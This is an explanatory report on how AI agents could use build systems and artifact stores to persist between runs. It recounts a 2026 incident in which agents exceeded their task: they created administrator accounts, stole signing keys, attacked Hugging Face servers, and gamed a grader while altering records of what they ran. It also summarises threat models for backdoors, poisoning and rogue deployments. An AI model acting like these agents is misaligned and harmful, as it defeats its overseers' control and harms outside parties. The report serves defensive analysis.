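# Build systems and artifact stores as persistence channels for a misaligned model inside an AI lab

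## What build systems and artifact stores do, and why a misaligned model could use them

A build system turns the source code that programmers write into files that a computer can run. An artifact store keeps those files and distributes them to the people and machines that need them. AI companies depend on both for nearly everything they make, including the software that trains and monitors their models. The models now use these systems too, because a model that repairs a program has to fetch packages, build the code and test it.

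A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could use a build system or artifact store to leave behind information, altered files or a means of access that remain after its run ends. Security engineers call this persistence. A run is one session of a model at work, from its first instruction until the surrounding software shuts it down. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported that this happened in 2026, when AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) left notes for one another and a lasting user account in one of its internal package stores.

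Tampering with builds is an old concern in computer security, but the suspected attacker is usually an outsider or a dishonest employee. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts where effort would be most useful. Working out how an AI system might attack the infrastructure that hosts it ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. It was not among the ten most important priorities, though rules for what agents may do ranked third on that list. Several of the paper's authors work for firms that sell AI security services, which is a reason to take the exact ranking lightly.

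### From a code change to a running program

Suppose an engineer at an AI company wants to fix a bug in the program that logs what the company's models do. The code is stored in a source repository, a database that holds the current code and every earlier version. The engineer copies the code, edits it and proposes the change. Colleagues review it, and increasingly software checks it too. Once an authorized person approves the change, the repository merges it into the main version.

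Each proposal also triggers continuous integration (CI), in which a server automatically fetches the proposed code, builds it, runs the project's tests and reports whether they pass. The instructions for these steps usually sit in the same repository as the code, so an edit to a project can also change how the company tests it.

The build uses far more than the few lines the engineer edited. Most programs consist largely of packages, which are bundles of code that other people wrote, and those packages need further packages. The build system fetches them all, translates the code into a form that machines can run, and produces an artifact. For software that runs on servers, the artifact is often a container image, which contains the program and everything it needs to run. The artifact depends on the source code, the packages, the build tools and the machine that ran them, and even a careful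 review of the engineer's edit checks only the first of these.

The finished image goes to the artifact store, which files it under a name and a version. The store also computes a digest, a short number that changes if the file's contents change. The same service often caches public packages, keeping a local copy of each one fetched so that later builds don't have to download it again. Companies like this caching because builds keep working when a public site is down and the build machines don't need direct internet access. OpenAI gives both reasons for the internal package mirrors in its research environment.

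Finally, deployment software pulls the image from the store and starts it, without anyone rereading the source code. If the software requests the image by name, it gets whatever the store currently has under that name, unless it also specifies a particular digest and checks the result, in which case it gets that exact file or an error.

### From a training run to a model in use

A model checkpoint is a file or set of files that holds a model's weights, the numbers the model has learned so far in training. A training run starts as an ordinary program. The company's scheduler pulls a container image from the artifact store, and the program inside reads training data and periodically saves a checkpoint. If a machine fails, training resumes from the latest checkpoint. Evaluation jobs load checkpoints to test them, and later stages of training start from them. Eventually the company copies a checkpoint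 to its serving systems, where another program loads it and uses it to answer requests.

Checkpoints are harder to verify than code. Engineers can't tell what a model will do by reading its billions of weights, as they can with a program's source code. A company can also rebuild a program in minutes, but repeating a large training run to compare the results would be prohibitively expensive. The programs that prepare the data, run the training, score the model and serve it all come through the build system, so a bad package can affect a model's training without anyone touching the checkpoint.

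Companies differ in whom they let write to each of these places. A common arrangement looks like this:

| Part | What it holds | Who normally may write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Source repository | Code and its history | Engineers and coding agents propose; a merge needs approval, often from a second person |
| CI configuration | Instructions for building and testing | Anyone who may change the code, usually under the same approval |
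| Build machines | Working files and build caches | The CI service's own account, and the engineers who maintain it |
| Artifact store, release area | Finished packages and container images | The build system's account and a few administrators |
| Artifact store, public-package cache | Copies of outside packages | The store itself, when a user requests a package it lacks |
| Checkpoint storage | Model weights | The training job's account and the researchers in charge of the run |
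| Serving systems | Programs and checkpoints in use | Deployment software, after a release decision |

The build system's machine account can publish files that ordinary engineers can't publish by hand, and other machines accept those files because they came from the build system. A defender who lists only the people with access will therefore miss many of the accounts that can publish files.

### Why models have engineering access

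Models have this access because it makes them useful. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes how the company uses its own Claude models, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The amount of code per engineer had been flat for four years and began to climb when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it for an engineer to copy.

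The same account describes a debugging task that Claude could not have done without access to live training jobs. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster, and Claude worked through the running jobs, changing one setting at a time, until it found the cause and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and the company estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

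Claude also reviews proposed code changes before they merge. Anthropic estimates that this automated review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. Those bugs were honest mistakes by skilled engineers, so the estimate does not establish whether a model would flag a flaw that another copy of itself had inserted deliberately.

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write that internal models and the employees who use them can often reach codebases, training infrastructure, safety evaluations, security controls and model weights. They expect automated research to require more of this access. Outsiders often have not yet examined these models. Anthropic, for instance, used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026.

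A company could deny its models all access to build systems and artifact stores, and for some tasks it should. But a coding agent is much less useful if it cannot install packages or run tests, so the practical question is which writes to allow and who else can see the results.

### Finishing the task and scheming

A model can misuse an artifact store for very different reasons. In the milder case, the model is trying to complete its task or get a high score on it, and uses a method its developer never meant to allow. Researchers call this reward hacking when the model earns its score that way. OpenAI puts its agents' conduct in 2026 in this category, describing it as a byproduct of their attempts to solve the tests.

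A scheming model strategically pursues unintended aims while hiding them from its developer. It might do its assigned work well for months and misbehave only where it expects nobody to notice. Delaney and colleagues want companies to consider covert acts that include deliberately underperforming on tests, behaving well only during evaluations, and sabotaging the next model's training. They exclude incompetence, so writing broken code because a task was too hard does not make a model misaligned or scheming.

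The difference matters a great deal for detection. A model trying to finish a task has less reason to hide what it did, and its behaviour makes sense once an investigator knows the task. A schemer would choose when to act and where to hide. Motive matters less for cleanup, because anyone who finds an unauthorised account can use it, and a note that one model left to pass a test can help another model with worse aims. So defenders don't need to settle whether current models scheme before deciding that a package store should not accept files from test runs.

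### How a store becomes a memory

A language model usually has no memory of its earlier runs. It starts each run with its weights, its instructions, and whatever files and tools the developer has supplied. Its work during a run does not change the weights unless the developer later trains on the record of that work. Some products save notes between sessions, but the developer chose this and can inspect the notes.

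Developers strengthen this separation by running a model's code in sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments. OpenAI's research environment was designed to give each run its own container. Deleting a container also deletes its files, and runs on different tasks should have no way to influence one another.

Sandboxed runs all need packages, and they may all get them from the same store, which keeps files for later users. If runs can both read from and write to the store, one run can leave a file for another to find, even if the two never run at the same time and no network connection joins their sandboxes. The store then acts as shared memory for separate runs. This requires only ordinary write permission and a later run that looks in the right place.

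Persistence between runs weakens a common assumption in safety testing, that each run starts fresh. An evaluator who watches a model solve a hard problem wants to know whether the model worked it out or read an answer left by an earlier run. A dangerous plan that is too long or complicated for one run also becomes more feasible if the next run can pick up where the last one stopped.

### What can outlast a run

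The simplest thing a misaligned model can leave behind is information, such as a request for help, a partial solution, a description of the network or a password. It has no effect until a later model reads it and acts on it, and deleting it is enough to remove it unless someone has made a copy. But it is hard to find, because security tools mostly look for harmful programs and strange connections, and a note is just text stored where text is normal.

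In security, a foothold is unauthorised access that an intruder can return to, such as an extra user account, a login token that has not expired or a copied signing key (a secret that marks a file or token as genuine). A foothold survives the end of the run. It can also survive the repair of the flaw that first let the intruder in, because every system that checks the account or key accepts it as valid. The company has to revoke the access and then investigate what else somebody did with it in the meantime.

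An altered artifact can do harm without any later model's help. Once a changed package or container image is in the store, ordinary builds fetch it and ordinary servers run it, authorized by people who don't know it was changed. It can affect the logging program from the earlier example, so that the company sees less of what its models do. It can also affect the training of a successor model, a later model whose code, data or tools an earlier one helped to make. Deleting the altered file is then not enough, because every program built from it may carry the change, and so may any checkpoint that such a program trained.

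In practice, these kinds of persistence would mix. A model with access can alter artifacts, and it can leave a note so the next run can find that access. A risk report by Anthropic includes code backdoors, poisoned training data and lasting unauthorised copies of a model among its pathways to harm. Distinguishing the kinds still helps when deciding what to protect first. Stopping test runs from writing to a company's package store would prevent many of the notes, but would do little about a coding agent whose legitimate job is to change the source code.

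### The model as an insider

Because the model already has authorized access, the nearest familiar threat is the dishonest employee. Delaney and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI counts sabotage by models among the insider threats that companies must guard against. They treat models and employees as separate threats but examine both by means, motive and opportunity. Much of the existing advice on limiting an employee's opportunity also applies to models. Least privilege, which means giving each user only the access its task needs, limits a model as well as a person, and so does requiring a second approval for sensitive changes.

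The analogy with a dishonest engineer starts to fail when a company runs many copies of a model. A company may employ one dishonest engineer among hundreds of honest ones, and requiring two people to approve a change works because the dishonest one would have trouble finding an accomplice. Copies of a model share the same weights, so if one has an unintended aim, the others may well have it too, and they may arrive at the same plan without discussing it. A second approval from another copy therefore gives much less assurance than one from a person or a quite different model. Identical copies also help the defender. A company can give the same model a staged opportunity to misbehave thousands of times and count how often it does, which no employer can do with an engineer. If the company finds a problem, it can withdraw the model everywhere at once.

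Speed gives the model a clearer advantage. By Anthropic's count, its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company admits that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they are a fair measure of how much somebody has to read. It expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep pace. A week-long insider investigation is reasonable when the suspect is a person writing code by hand, but agents can make many changes in that week, and other people's builds may have picked up some of them.

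The defender's best advantage is that a model often writes out its reasoning before it acts, and the company can keep and search that text. Employers have no such record of a disloyal employee's thoughts. OpenAI made monitoring this written reasoning part of its plan after the 2026 incident. Monitoring gives only a partial view because a model may reach a decision without writing down its reasons, so Delaney and colleagues want companies to report how well their models can reason covertly. Monitoring also helps only if the reasoning is recorded and a person or automated system reads it in time to act.

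## How OpenAI's agents used an internal package store in 2026

OpenAI hosted a copy of Artifactory, a commercial package store made by JFrog, inside its research environment. Training and test runs fetched their packages from it, and many of them logged in with the same credential. The store did little to separate its users, so an agent could see what other agents had fetched or left there. Outside researchers studied the week from July 7 to July 13. For the months before and the days after, the public record depends almost entirely on OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

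### From a stray file to an outage

The first file that OpenAI knows an agent left in the store dates from April 20. The company does not explain what it was for, but describes a similar file from May 8. During a training run, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but its sandbox had no internet access, which made the task impossible without OpenAI intending it. The agent kept looking for a way to finish it and tried to make the package store fetch the documents. The attempt failed and left a file behind as a side effect.

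On May 12 an agent in a similar position left a file on purpose. It needed a protein database it could not reach, guessed that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, and wrote a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Its written reasoning, which appears in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), suggests it did not expect much from the idea. But from May 13 other agents exploring the store came across notes like this one and added their own, until they had what OpenAI calls a message board. Building it required only the credential OpenAI had given them for installing packages, not a security flaw.

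By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the security incident in July still did not know that the board existed, or why it mattered.

The agents gained administrator access to the store through another flaw on June 26, during a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Within half an hour, they had created two administrator accounts. They also installed extensions that let them run commands on the store's server.

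A monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning the next day. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A fuller investigation began only after the agents' heavy traffic brought the store down late on July 4. Responders examining the store found an unauthorised account, the extensions and altered settings.

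OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a fresh copy running on July 6. It removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the route agents had used to become administrators. The rebuild also erased the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect. These repairs did not stop one run from leaving something in the store for another.

### A second board after the rebuild

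OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents again reached the internet through the rebuilt store just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than two days after it went live. Later that day they found a new way to leave each other messages that required only the permissions for installing packages.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traced how the busiest board began. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The agent that started the board had concluded that its task was impossible because the flaw it was supposed to exploit could not reveal the answer. It had noticed other agents using the same store, so it left a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

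About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger reasoning budget. The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent later assigned work to hundreds of others. Agents also backed up their notes to the board, because their containers sometimes reset and wiped recent work.

Impossible tasks seem to explain much of the board's appeal. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22%), but OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. On those figures, an unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason.

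Within hours, agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task without doing the task. They kept going because they had read the paper describing the test and believed that an automatic grader would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. As OpenAI points out, nothing the agents did afterwards to fool the grader improved their scores.

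The same mistaken belief led the agents to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues found that most agents mainly wanted information about the grader, although early coverage, such as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Using login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, the agents ran code on 41 of the platform's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

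### The substituted container image

Agents also tried to change what the store delivered. In each ExploitGym task, an agent has to attack a target program running in a separate container. Agents built easier versions of these targets and looked for a way to get them used. Starting on July 9, a flaw in the store let one run put its own image in the cache under the name of a trusted image for CyberGym, a closely related test.

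A machine that requested the trusted image by name could then have received the agents' version and run it automatically. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution in the cache had worked, but found no evidence that any workload fetched or ran the substituted image. Wijk and colleagues also saw agents place altered targets in the cache, but never saw the store deliver one. They thought the plan might have had no chance of working, because the targets may never have come from that cache. OpenAI takes the danger more seriously, saying that creating or restarting a suitable container could have been enough to run the agents' image.

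The agents took steps to keep their altered files in place. Two agents agreed to watch each other's altered image and restore it if it disappeared, so that it would survive if either agent crashed. In another case, an image vanished while the agent responsible for it was silent. A teammate announced that it would step in, waited for objections and put back a copy it had saved. A defender who deleted such a file might therefore have seen it return without a new break-in.

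Some agents went further and tried to disable their own targets so that the replacements might come from the altered cache. An agent whose experiment failed would have no target left and would almost certainly fail its task. Wijk and colleagues saw none of these attempts succeed.

### Keys that a different model found

On July 13, agents used another flaw to run code inside the store and copy its signing key. With that key, they could produce administrator credentials that the store accepted as genuine. They used one of these credentials to list the store's users, groups and permissions.

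Six days later, in a separate test run, agents powered by a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. They also found code for using the key material, created a new administrator credential, and regained control of the store. OpenAI notes that they didn't need to keep a hidden program running there because they could generate new credentials whenever they wanted.

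This is the clearest public example of what one model left behind giving another model access. The second model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, but its later training was different. According to *'Warning shots' for AI*, a timeline by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the second model's agents had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the earlier agents had left the keys for this model in particular, but they had left them where a later reader could find them, which was enough to give it access.

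Agents then gained full control of a research computing cluster on July 19. They took access tokens for the CI platform that served OpenAI's sandbox environment and read 956 secrets from a cloud credential store, including some that belonged to OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. The CI tokens are especially concerning because other systems trust a build system's account. OpenAI describes no case in which agents used the tokens to alter a build, but the agents used the credentials they had gathered to create new connections that may have exposed part of the environment to the internet.

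Unusual use of the store's credentials set off an alert that day, and OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym runs. In the early hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

### What METR and Redwood could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between late July and mid-August. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the busiest message board, which contained over 70,000 messages and files. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and judged that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym at the time, so most agents never joined the board. Over 90% of the agents already established on the board when the attack began took part in it.

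The investigators tested whether they had the right transcripts by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 and the likely author of six more. The test mattered because OpenAI had earlier selected a smaller set of about 285 transcripts that covered only around 30% of the messages about the attack. OpenAI then supplied the larger set and invited the investigators back.

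The investigators could not read so much text in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's publicly available model. The same model powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the unreleased research model powered the rest. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes caught late, and they tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident they would have detected it. The totals deserve more trust than the descriptions of what particular agents wanted, because they come from searches and classifications that the investigators could check in several ways.

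OpenAI paid no fee but supplied free use of its models, worth about $400,000. It could also remove non-public information from the published findings. The investigators wrote that, apart from the removals they marked, nothing removed was important to their conclusions. They also said that they wanted other companies to invite them in after future incidents, and that this had influenced some decisions about drafting and wording, but they stood by their conclusions.

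The investigators' limited scope leaves a larger gap. Almost all of the transcripts date from July 7 or later, and the study ends on July 13. The investigators therefore did not examine how the first board grew in May, and they saw only one transcript from the first takeover of the store in June. They also did not review the events of July 19, when a different model recovered the keys. Outsiders have checked little of OpenAI's account of lasting access, which matters most to someone defending an artifact store.

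### What the agents left behind

The events include all three kinds of persistence: information, footholds and altered artifacts. The evidence that later runs benefited is much stronger for some kinds than for others.

| What agents left | Kind of persistence | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on the first board, from May 12 | Information | Helped other agents reach the internet by May 26 |
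| Notes and files on the second board, from July 8 | Information | About 1,200 agents took part, and some inherited unfinished projects |
| Administrator accounts, from June 26 | Foothold | Gave access that did not depend on the original run |
| Extensions on the store's server, first run on June 29 | Altered software and foothold | Let agents run commands until the store went down |
| Access tokens valid for a year, from July 9 | Foothold | Later attempts to gain administrator rights failed |
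| Substituted container image, from July 9 | Altered artifact | OpenAI found no evidence of use |
| Signing-key material, found on July 19 | Information and foothold | Gave a different model administrator access |

Information mattered most in this case. Newly arrived agents learned from the board's notes what earlier agents had tried and which credentials worked. The signing key belongs in two categories because it was ordinary text until an agent used it.

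The altered artifacts had much less effect. The agents got one into the cache under a name that other systems trusted, which is the hard part of such an attack. But there is no sign in the record that another workload ran it, that it reached a released product, or that any agent tampered with a successor model by this route. The case shows models obtaining the kind of write access they would need to corrupt a successor through a package store, but it does not prove that they can do so.

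The research model behind most of the July activity had been in training while the first board was active. It may have learned from using the notes there, and deleting them in the rebuild would not have undone that. Wijk and colleagues also mention a later wave of agents that rediscovered the second board after July 13 and copied the first wave's habit of signing messages, but they did not study this later group.

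### An outlier, or a long step towards loss of control

OpenAI explains the incident as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario". Some of the tasks were impossible, the models rarely gave up, and messages from other agents drew them away from what OpenAI had asked them to do. The tests also ran without many of OpenAI's product safeguards. OpenAI later repeated the test with a product's instructions and surrounding software, and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

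That experiment is good evidence that the setting mattered, but it is less reassuring for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once. A similar reduction would have left about seven of the roughly 700 attackers, and one agent had been enough to start the main board. The comparison is rough, since the experiment did not measure attacks on Hugging Face. Still, rare behaviour matters more when a store can pass its results to every later run.

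The attack on Hugging Face was more of an "outlier" than the agents' use of the store. Agents set up a board in May and, after the rebuild, started two separate ones within hours on July 8. Researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had generally tended to improvise boards since at least May, and there have been similar reports about other companies' agents. OpenAI also acknowledges that it trains at too large a scale to easily ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way. Agents that get stuck on a task and have access to a shared store are therefore likely to be a normal part of running a lab.

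*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, by a critic of the company, argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic, and objects that OpenAI's technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. OpenAI's shorter public account quotes some of it, as do Wijk and colleagues, so the objection applies more to the technical report than to the whole public record. Better isolation and monitoring would have prevented much of what happened, but the lack of them does not explain why so many agents joined in after recognising that the attack was outside their task.

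Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, took a much darker view in a personal capacity. The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety* quotes Cotra calling the incident "far more severe than previous publicly documented misalignment incidents". Cotra compared it with the reward hacks known six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test or read an answer file. In this incident, over a thousand agents had cooperated on projects that outlasted individual runs. Cotra judged it to be more than halfway from those earlier cases to an AI takeover that begins with control of the AI company itself.

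The investigation supports the first part of this comparison well. The number of agents, their division of labour and the way they passed work from one run to another go far beyond a model editing its own test. "More than halfway" is a personal judgement, and there is no scale for measuring it. It also depends on future agents coming to want lasting control, or at least finding it useful for their other goals. Cotra acknowledged that these agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky, and going from fooling a grader to hiding from an entire company could prove a much larger step than the earlier ones. Even so, the access that agents obtained on July 19 was dangerous whatever their motive.

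The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel wrote, in a passage that The Peak also quotes, that the public evidence was consistent with agents having set up rogue internal deployments at some point after July 12. A rogue internal deployment is a copy of a model running on the company's own computers without authorisation or the usual safeguards. The public record does not rule this out, particularly since agents had administrator control of a cluster on July 19. But the record for those days is thin enough to be consistent with many things, and OpenAI reports no such deployment. It says that it removed the known footholds, began rebuilding the cluster and locked down the weights of the models involved. Patel's suggestion is weak evidence that a rogue copy existed, but it is a good reason to want an outside review of that week.

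### Whether the agents were scheming

Some experts rejected the more dramatic descriptions from the start. "Was this really running amok? No," the security specialist Alan Woodward told Scientific American in July, before the detailed reports came out. He was largely right if running amok means abandoning the task to rebel, since most agents were still trying to pass their test. But *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren’t just* argues that they broke both the letter and the spirit of their instructions, which were to use one particular flaw against one particular target, to get a higher apparent score. They were therefore not just following orders too literally.

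This makes the agents misaligned, but scheming would also mean hiding their aims from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found many agents planning to deceive the automatic grader, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some altered record of what the agent had run. Agents also worked around automated security checks. But they seldom reasoned about hiding from humans, and wrote quite openly about their cheating. In the strongest example of deceiving people, which concerned Hugging Face, an agent described a malicious code change as temporary diagnostics.

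Many of the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some called it unethical. A few refused to take part. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought reporting the attack wasn't their job, while others saw no easy way to report it and did not look for one.

*Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI* similarly concludes that the agents seem to have been seeking a score and that the case does not look like scheming. It still treats them as a serious threat, because a company could not trust such models to do AI research that speeds up the company's progress.

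Score-seeking doesn't easily explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, telling one another that the sacrifice was worthwhile. Many of these agents believed the grader would disqualify them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose. OpenAI suspects that the cooperation came from training in which agents work together using an approved tool. Both explanations are plausible, and neither requires a secret long-term plan. But a willingness to sacrifice their own success to help other copies would also be useful to models that did have such a plan.

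*The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren’t just* describes a separate Reuters report that an agent in internal testing left notes in OpenAI's infrastructure on how agents could free themselves from internal constraints. This behavior is harder to explain as an attempt to solve a test. Nobody has established whether it was connected to the Hugging Face attack, and it is difficult to say what the notes were for without knowing the agent's task.

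The evidence against scheming is also weaker than it may appear, since it depends largely on agents having written down their reasoning and on another model having read it correctly. These agents were easy to notice because their traffic crashed the store on July 4 and their unusual use of credentials set off the alert on July 19. A scheming model could have left a single note or key in the same store and waited, so OpenAI's experience shows little about how long it would take to find such a model.

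## Setting out the threat: what AI companies and reviewers say could happen

OpenAI's agents were easy to notice, but defenders also have to plan for models that might not be. Security teams do this with a threat model, which lists the assets worth protecting, the people and programs that can change them, and the harm a bad change could do. An AI company should include its models among those programs.

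Anthropic has published several threat models of this kind. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* (February 2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, and a company-wide report followed in August. Each report examines a list of "pathways" by which a misaligned model could make a later disaster more likely. Five of those pathways could run through a build system or an artifact store.

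### Turning the worry into a list

Anthropic gives priority to versions of the threat that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by about half. Each pathway ends in a condition that makes a catastrophe easier to bring about, such as a hidden weakness in the company's code, rather than in the catastrophe itself. This framing suits the study of persistence, because a package altered by a model may do no immediate harm.

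The five pathways involve five main assets: the company's software, training data, model weights, computing clusters and safety research results. Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, but Anthropic says the model had the opportunity to take most of the actions in the pathways. The company therefore couldn't rule out any pathway based on the model's limited access alone.

For a pathway to cause harm, a model has to attempt it and the attempt has to succeed. Anthropic assesses these separately, so its argument has this form:

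*probability of harm = probability of an attempt × probability that the attempt succeeds*

Evidence about how likely a model is to make an attempt comes from tests of its behaviour and records of its training. Evidence about how likely an attempt is to succeed comes from the company's monitoring and security. Delaney and colleagues borrow the terms means, motive and opportunity from work on dishonest employees. Motive affects the probability of an attempt, while means and opportunity affect the probability that it succeeds. The team that runs an artifact store has little influence over a model's motives but a lot over what the model can do there.

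Anthropic puts no numbers into this formula. It grades each reason for reassurance as strong, moderate or weak, so a "moderate" grade describes how much a safeguard helps and does not directly measure how likely the harm is.

In February, Anthropic also rated how often a model would have to misbehave for each pathway to work, and how complex the task would be. If a pathway requires many separate bad acts, the model probably needs a consistent hidden aim, which testing has a fair chance of revealing. If it requires great skill, the model may fail. If it requires neither, preventing harm depends much more on the safeguards specific to that pathway. Shared stores reduce the number of acts required, because a model can alter a widely used package once and other people's builds will then include the change.

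### Code backdoors

A backdoor is a weakness hidden in software so that it can be exploited later. Anthropic worries about backdoors that later models would find fairly easily but engineers would not. In February it judged that planting one would take few acts but a lot of skill. The backdoor would have to add something beyond the flaws that any large codebase already has, and be much more visible to a future model than to the people reviewing the code.

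Anthropic gave three reasons for reassurance and graded all of them moderate. First, Opus 4.6 seemed unlikely to try, since it had planted nothing in staged tests involving important internal code. Second, employees watch much of the model's work as it happens, automated monitors read records of it afterwards, and reviewers check proposed changes before they merge. Third, ordinary security measures, such as limits on network traffic, would make a backdoor harder to use once it was there.

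The grades were the same in April, but Anthropic had a clearer idea of how a backdoor might come about. The company thought that if Mythos Preview ever inserted one, it would most likely be a side effect of getting around a technical obstacle in another task. Three months later, OpenAI's agents behaved much like this, leaving administrator accounts and extensions in a package store while trying to pass a test.

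Anthropic had anticipated the right kind of motive, but its defences are less well suited to what OpenAI's agents did. Reviewing code before a merge only helps when the change goes through a merge, and creating an account directly in a package store or placing a container image in its cache doesn't involve one. Monitoring the agent's actions could still catch both, so Anthropic's second reason probably deserves some credit for this part of the system, but less than it does for source code.

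The February report also listed findings that would undermine its argument. One was a model of roughly the same ability inserting an effective backdoor that stayed in production code undetected. This would count even if someone had instructed the model to try. The standard is useful for other companies because they could test for it in an authorised internal exercise.

### Poisoned training data

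Poisoning training data means planting examples that teach a model something its developer does not want. Anthropic considers the possibility that a model writing or editing its successor's training data could use it to give the successor an aim the developer did not intend, perhaps one that appears only in certain circumstances. In April it excluded cases where a successor picks up habits from its predecessor's outputs without anyone having planted them.

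A model attempting this would have to plant enough examples to change the successor, while keeping each one from looking like proof of tampering and the total small enough that nobody investigated. Anthropic thought changing the successor would take much more data than one run could produce, so a single lapse would not be enough. The company found no sign of such an aim in Opus 4.6 and treated this as a strong reason for reassurance.

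By April that grade had fallen to moderate. The grade for data review and monitoring fell from moderate to weak, although Anthropic described much the same routine in both reports, with automatic filters over much, but not all, of the data and regular spot checks by hand. In the April report, Anthropic also acknowledged that review is unlikely to help if somebody alters a small part of a dataset after the filters have run. It expected its monitoring of agents to be more likely to catch such a change.

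The admission matters for artifact stores because a dataset that has passed its checks is stored like any other file, and its safety depends on who can write to it before training starts. OpenAI's message board also weakens the argument about quantity. Agents there inherited unfinished projects from earlier runs, so the output of one run doesn't firmly limit what several could do. Corrupting a successor undetected would still go far beyond sharing notes about a test, and no public case comes close to it. A later section covers defences for training data.

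### Copied weights and rogue deployments

Two of the pathways end with a copy of the model running unseen by its developer. In self-exfiltration, the model copies its weights, or another model's, to an outside server and runs there. A rogue internal deployment stays on the company's own systems. It might have its own chips or be a program with privileged access to a model the company is already running. Anthropic classifies rogue deployments that last less than a few days as targeted sabotage instead.

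The internal version has the weakest defences by Anthropic's own ratings. In February, Anthropic rated Opus 4.6's apparent lack of interest in launching a rogue copy as a moderate defence and its own monitoring as a weak one. It noted that even one successful launch could have serious consequences. In April, it lowered the first rating to weak as well. A model might find a rogue copy useful for ordinary work, for instance to get around a permission restriction or a usage limit on a service.

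The one moderate reason left was new. Anthropic had no evidence that a rogue copy of Mythos Preview would be used for harm, even if the model did launch one. This is uncomfortable to rely on, since it concerns how a model behaves after it has escaped its normal supervision. The other reassurance is that AI chips are valuable and many employees might notice if some were missing, but Anthropic grades this as weak too. A company could improve on it by keeping a complete record of which programs its deployment software has started and who approved them.

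The monitoring grade for self-exfiltration fell from moderate to weak between the two reports. In February Anthropic expected a model to fail visibly much more often than it succeeded, but in April it said only that a model would not necessarily succeed on its first attempt. It also stopped listing the model's difficulty in paying for its own computing as a separate reason, although it still thought a self-sustaining operation was near or beyond Mythos Preview's abilities.

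One of the remaining moderate reasons is that the stakes are limited. Anthropic argues that catching a model trying to escape might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it. This seems too relaxed, because the same report acknowledges that criminals could steal the weights from an escaped copy stored somewhere less secure. Once weights have left the company, nobody can be sure of getting every copy back. An artifact store or build machine that can send large files to the internet deserves protection for this reason alone.

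### Targeted sabotage of safety research

A model could also interfere with the research meant to make later models safe. Anthropic distinguishes diffuse sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does slightly poor work across many tasks, from targeted sabotage, in which it takes a few well-chosen actions, such as inserting a damaging bug or tampering with an experiment to reverse its result. In experiments Anthropic has since published, models covertly changed AI research that they objected to.

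Targeted sabotage is more relevant to build systems. A researcher may check every line of an experiment but still rely on a shared package to score it. If somebody has altered that package, the result is wrong even though the experiment's own code looks fine.

Anthropic graded its two main reasons as moderate in both February and April. The first was that its direct tests for sabotage had not found a consistent inclination towards it, and the second was that it expected monitoring to catch clumsy attempts. In April it added a weak reason, that its researchers avoid relying too heavily on any one result.

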